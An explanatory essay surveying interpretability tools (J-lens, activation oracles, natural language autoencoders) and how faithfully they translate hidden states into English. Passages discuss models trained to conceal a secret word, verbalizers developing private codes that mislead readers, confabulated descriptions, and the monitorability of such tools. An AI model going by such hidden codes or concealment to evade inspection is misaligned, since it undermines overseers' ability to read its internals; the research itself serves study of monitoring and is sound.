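A model could have a grammatical category that the J-lens does not label, because the J-lens finds the direction for "verb" by looking for changes that make the model more likely to produce the token "verb". Suppose a model marks every verb with some other direction, which later layers use to choose the next word but which never leads the model to write "verb". The J-lens would not show this direction as "verb", even though it would be an internal category of verbs. The adjective example is therefore evidence against the English label shown in the diagram, but not against a category of adjectives.

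In the middle layers, feed-forward steps amplify word directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign of the word directions' special role. Butlin and colleagues raise a related concern that a method that selects directions by their effect on output should be expected to find influential ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites later work that supports this concern, which found that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A grammatical signal that only one nearby step uses would be easy to overlook.

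The J-lens is also least reliable in the early layers, where one might most expect to find grammar. Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model, although probes can identify parts of speech from the earliest layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack word-like content or the lens fails to detect it.

One of their experiments suggests that something changes at that depth. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's word vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The change is not an artifact of the J-lens, because this measurement didn't use it. The experiment doesn't rule out labels in earlier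 layers, though.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows why the lens may be part of the problem. It replaces all the remaining layers with a single matrix, which can't reproduce their non-linear steps. The matrix is an average of many local slopes, and that average is guaranteed to equal the slope of the best linear fit only if the hidden states follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. Averaging over all positions also adds noise, and the lens found the correct intermediate concepts more often when it was built from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects.

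The J-lens also has only one direction per token, so it can display "adjective" but not "past participle". What it can display therefore depends on the model's vocabulary. Nanda and two colleagues found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen after ambiguous lines of text. An English vocabulary has no single token for that phrase. Subtracting these tokens' directions made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay, but this result is preliminary and comes from a few hand-picked prompts.

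*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the lens to phrases. One of its prompts describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unspoken step is "black hole", but the J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place. The paper's method, Concept Lens, has the model complete such fragments into candidate phrases. It then runs the model on each candidate, derives a direction from the resulting hidden states, and checks how well that direction matches the original.

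On 2,400 prompts in each of five open models, the right phrase was among the top ten results in 36.6% of cases with fragments from the J-lens and 54.5% with fragments from a similar method called the R-lens. An earlier extension by Gurnee and colleagues, which needs a fixed list of phrases, reached 21.7%. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, it was among the top ten in 80 to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. Most failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates, and a grammatical label such as "past participle" could be missed for the same reason.

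## Translating hidden states into English

The annotation analogy's last assumption is that English could fully express what a hidden state contains. SAE labels and J-lens word lists provide only fragments, since neither method connects its items. Verbalizers use a language model to turn a hidden state into running text. To translate a hidden state without loss, that text would have to be entirely true and include everything later layers can use.

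### Asking a model about a hidden state

The earliest verbalizers need no training. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state from one run into a new prompt and lets the model continue from there. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar method to have Llama write out words it had received as several tokens. The technique works poorly on whole sentences. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave verbalizers the hidden state at the last token of short texts and scored their answers to questions about each text's main idea and details. With hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1.

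An activation oracle scored 0.42 on the same test. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes such oracles as language models trained to answer any question about another model's hidden states, which they take as input. The training requires questions with known answers, so it covers only properties that researchers can already check.

According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the oracles' answers are often vague, and confidently wrong when asked for specifics. The paper also describes a problem it calls text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the words near the hidden state and bases its answer on them. Asked for the part of speech of "cash", an oracle could recover "to cash", work out the grammar itself and answer "verb", even if the hidden state had no direction for verbs.

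### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder with an English text in place of the dictionary entries. It has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a hidden state. Training works like this:

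1. Run the model on ordinary text, save the hidden state at one token and one layer, and rescale it to length 1.
2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the hidden state in place of one token's word vector. It writes four or five short passages.
3. Give the reconstructor only these passages. It processes them up to the same layer, and a learned matrix and offset turn its last hidden state into an estimate of the original.
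4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring its estimate closer to the original.
5. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of the same hidden state, and make the ones that led to better estimates more likely in future.

The fifth step is reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = −|hidden state − estimate|²

This training can't start with fresh copies of the model, because a verbalizer that has never received a hidden state as input writes nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read each text up to the chosen token and list the features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce this list from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

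Claude had seen the text but not the hidden state, so its summaries were guesses. The prompt suggested kinds of features to look for, such as unclosed brackets, genre and tone. An NLA therefore starts with categories that make sense to people, and the style of the summaries persists through the rest of training.

The reward doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To keep the text readable, the researchers also use a penalty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that this penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it gave after the warm start. The descriptions are fluent because training keeps them close to Claude's summaries, so their fluency is not evidence that hidden states resemble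 English.

### How much of the hidden state comes back

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of |hidden state − estimate|²) / (average of |hidden state − mean|²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always returning the average hidden state. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40% of the variance was lost. The first step also discards the hidden state's original length.

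A description of 500 tokens, about the longest an NLA writes, cannot specify an arbitrary hidden state exactly. At 17 bits per token, it can carry at most 8,500 bits, while a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B takes up 65,536 bits.

It could do so for a hidden state from a short text by quoting the text. But like a recovered prompt, the quotation would identify the hidden state without describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent complete quotation by using texts longer than the descriptions, though some descriptions still quote sentences word for word.

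A reconstructor can recover much of a hidden state from a short quotation of the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it explained 64% of the variance. The NLA they compared it with explained about 80%.

A high score can also hide the loss of a whole property. Suppose that verbs and nouns are equally common, that the total variance is 1, and that hidden states for verbs lie 0.1 above the average along the "verb" direction while those for nouns lie 0.1 below it. Part of speech then accounts for 0.1² = 0.01, or 1%, of the variance. For an NLA that otherwise scores 0.75, the possibilities are:

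| Description of a verb | Estimate along the "verb" direction | Added error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it a verb | +0.1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Omits part of speech | 0 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Calls it a noun | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

If the NLA treats nouns in the corresponding way and part of speech contributes separately to the hidden state, as assumed in the table, omitting part of speech lowers the fraction of variance explained by at most 0.01. The drop may be smaller, because a reconstructor given "to cash the" can infer that "cash" is a verb. An unexplained 25% of the variance could include 25 unrelated properties of this size. As with the unspoken concepts in two-step questions, a small share of the variance may still determine what the model does next.

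The last row applies only if the reconstructor interprets "noun" in its usual sense. If the verbalizer always swapped the labels "noun" and "verb", the reconstructor would learn during training to swap them back, and the score would return to 0.75.

### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by changing the wording of finished descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on their meaning. Compressing a description into two or three sentences lowered the score much more, as one would expect when information is lost.

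But many of the claims in the descriptions are false. The researchers had a second model extract claims about the input text and check them, and the share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. One description claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a specific source that did not appear in it. Claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

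*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports worse figures. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the preceding text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, this share rose as the reconstructions improved, whereas Anthropic had found that it stayed flat.

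One of their texts gives a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but got the name wrong, calling him "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". "Ellzell" ends in the same four letters as "Grizzell", so the hidden state may have provided part of the spelling.

These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the hidden state. NLA descriptions contain many expectations about the words to come, which can correctly describe what the model is about to predict even when nothing in the text so far supports them.

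### Identifying a hidden state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that many false claims can survive training because a description only has to identify the hidden state for reconstruction, even if it describes the state incorrectly. In their example, the first part of a description names the words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the score, and neither would replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, as long as the new words led to the same estimate.

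The same could happen with "cash". A description might include the phrase "his bank to cash" and the claim that the model has classified "cash" as a verb so that it can predict an object. The quoted phrase identifies the hidden state whether or not that claim is true.

Šekrst and Geld are right that a claim raises the score by moving the estimate closer to the original, and that a false claim can do this too. But they go too far when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to claims about what a state does, since they acknowledge in a footnote that such claims can change the estimate.

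Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which might seem to contradict this. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. This fits Šekrst and Geld's view that the score rewards closeness, which true claims about the text usually have.

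A description can identify a hidden state without being accurate. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently built a system much like an NLA for Qwen3-8B and tested it on 1,000 hidden states. In 95.7% of cases, the estimate produced from a description was closer to the original hidden state than to any of the others. Yet in a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description of the hidden state at "She" was about a Sarah giving away marbles.

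Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes. A language model read each description and answered a yes-or-no question, while a probe answered the same question from the hidden state itself. With hidden states from the last token, the results included:

| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
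| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |

The comparison is unfair to the verbalizer, because each probe was trained for its question while the verbalizer generated its descriptions without access to the question. But it still shows that the descriptions left out information that the hidden states contained.

Arithmetic is an even clearer example. Chalnev took the hidden state after prompts like "4 * 7 = ". When the answer had two digits, none of the English descriptions of these states gave the right number, and only 52% included the correct first digit. A linear probe identified the first digit every time.

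*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests the two abilities separately in one of Anthropic's released NLAs. A hidden state's own description led to a better reconstruction than descriptions of hidden states from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it led to a better reconstruction than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance.

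The test treats the NLA's own description as the true one. If some of the claims were already wrong before they were altered, there was no reason for the original to score better than the altered version, so the figure may somewhat understate how good the NLA is at this.

A larger test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) had a similar result. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Dingeto considers this figure a lower bound because the method often missed information that the hidden state was known to contain. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstructions, so the score must depend mainly on the general topic.

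Dingeto concludes that most of the specific facts were missing from the hidden states, since probes had trouble finding them too, but probes can't support so strong a conclusion. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a hidden state almost always determines the whole preceding text, even when no probe or verbalizer can recover that text.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes, where every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the NLAs developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A second reconstructor, trained separately, relied on them far less. The paraphrase tests suggest private codes aren't a major problem in the released NLAs.

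### Editing the description

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to Claude's hidden state:

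difference = estimate from edited text − estimate from original text

new hidden state = hidden state + α × |hidden state| × difference / |difference|

Here α sets the strength of the change. When it was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This procedure adds to the original hidden state, so whatever the description left out is still there. A stricter test of translation is to replace the hidden state with the estimate from the edited text. In Opus 4.6, this replacement did not change the rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had found rhyme planning. The failure in Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer, and it doesn't prove that the description had left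 out the planned rhyme.

Adding a "mouse" direction could also just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but the prompt also said even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference at one token. Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The effect is fragile, since Claude's answers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Claude's public interface.

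Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits work, but point out that the evidence comes from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. The changed state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases.

That matters for claims about what a model believes, but the annotation analogy requires only that the words correspond to something the model uses, and in these two cases they did. Šekrst and Geld suggest making such edits a routine check. If changing a claim doesn't affect the estimate, the score doesn't support the claim. If the estimate changes, researchers can add the difference between the two estimates to the hidden state and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

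### Checks that don't depend on reconstruction

An NLA might also be inferring its descriptions only from the surrounding words, as activation oracles may do. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with models that researchers had trained to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The descriptions named the right secret word at 14 to 27% of positions, although the NLA had been trained only on the original model. Text inversion can't explain this, because all three versions of each model received the same text.

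In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four released NLAs on hidden states that no text had produced. They made these by combining the hidden states of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The NLAs' descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", 80 to 87% of the time, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

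In the cases where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the fourth, the combined vector still produced the fourth word 77 to 82% of the time. The third word bringing the fourth to mind doesn't explain those cases, so the verbalizers must respond to the directions in a hidden state, including whether something has been added or taken away.

In another test, Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts to the hidden states of Qwen3-8B at layer 12 and checked whether the descriptions mentioned them. Their NLA had been trained on layer 24, yet it named the added concept more reliably from hidden states at layer 12 or 18 than from those at layer 24. So a description of one layer can miss information that was easier to read earlier in the network. Giving the verbalizer the hidden states of 28 layers together improved the results.

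Descriptions can even reveal information missing from the model's direct answers. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of essay writers, the age of bloggers and the period in which a book was written. For nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen's guesses were more accurate when it was given descriptions of its own hidden states than when it was given the text itself.

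### Rewarding more accurate descriptions

Several papers from autumn 2026 try to reduce the number of false claims. Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which compares the hidden state with a single estimate. Suppose that four hidden states are equally likely: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The correct description "horizontal" rules out the last two. The remaining two point in opposite directions, so any estimate of length 1 has an average squared distance of 2 from them, the same as for a guess made without the description. The verbalizer therefore gets no extra reward for the correct description.

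Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help to remove the noise. If noise has turned (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.6), the nearest candidate is (0, 1), but the word "horizontal" excludes it. Flow-NLA reduced the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

| Model | Released NLA | Retrained with the usual reward | Flow-NLA |
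|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text, but most of their claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues note that other differences between the setups may explain part of the improvement.

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy in the last 50 rounds of training, using a language model to compare each description with the text and several likely continuations. This substantially increased the share of correct claims, although the descriptions mentioned artificially added concepts less often. When they used the same kind of reward from the start, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. A description of a Korean language event at a university, for example,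 became an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training doesn't always help. All their measures improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen had solved mathematics problems and about when a book was written, even as the reconstructions continued to improve. They suspect that this information contributes too little to the reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaces it with information that contributes more.

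Zhao and colleagues trained a model to recover the original text from the hidden state instead of describing the state, with extra rewards for preserving the main idea, the details, and names and numbers. A separate model then answered questions using only the recovered text. For Llama-3.1-8B, their method beat the best earlier verbalizer by up to 17.1 percentage points on main ideas and 9.3 on details, but the best version scored only about 0.62 out of 1 on details, for texts of at most 64 tokens. Given the hidden state for "cash", a perfect version would return "John wants his bank to cash", and the reader would still have to work out that the last word is a verb.
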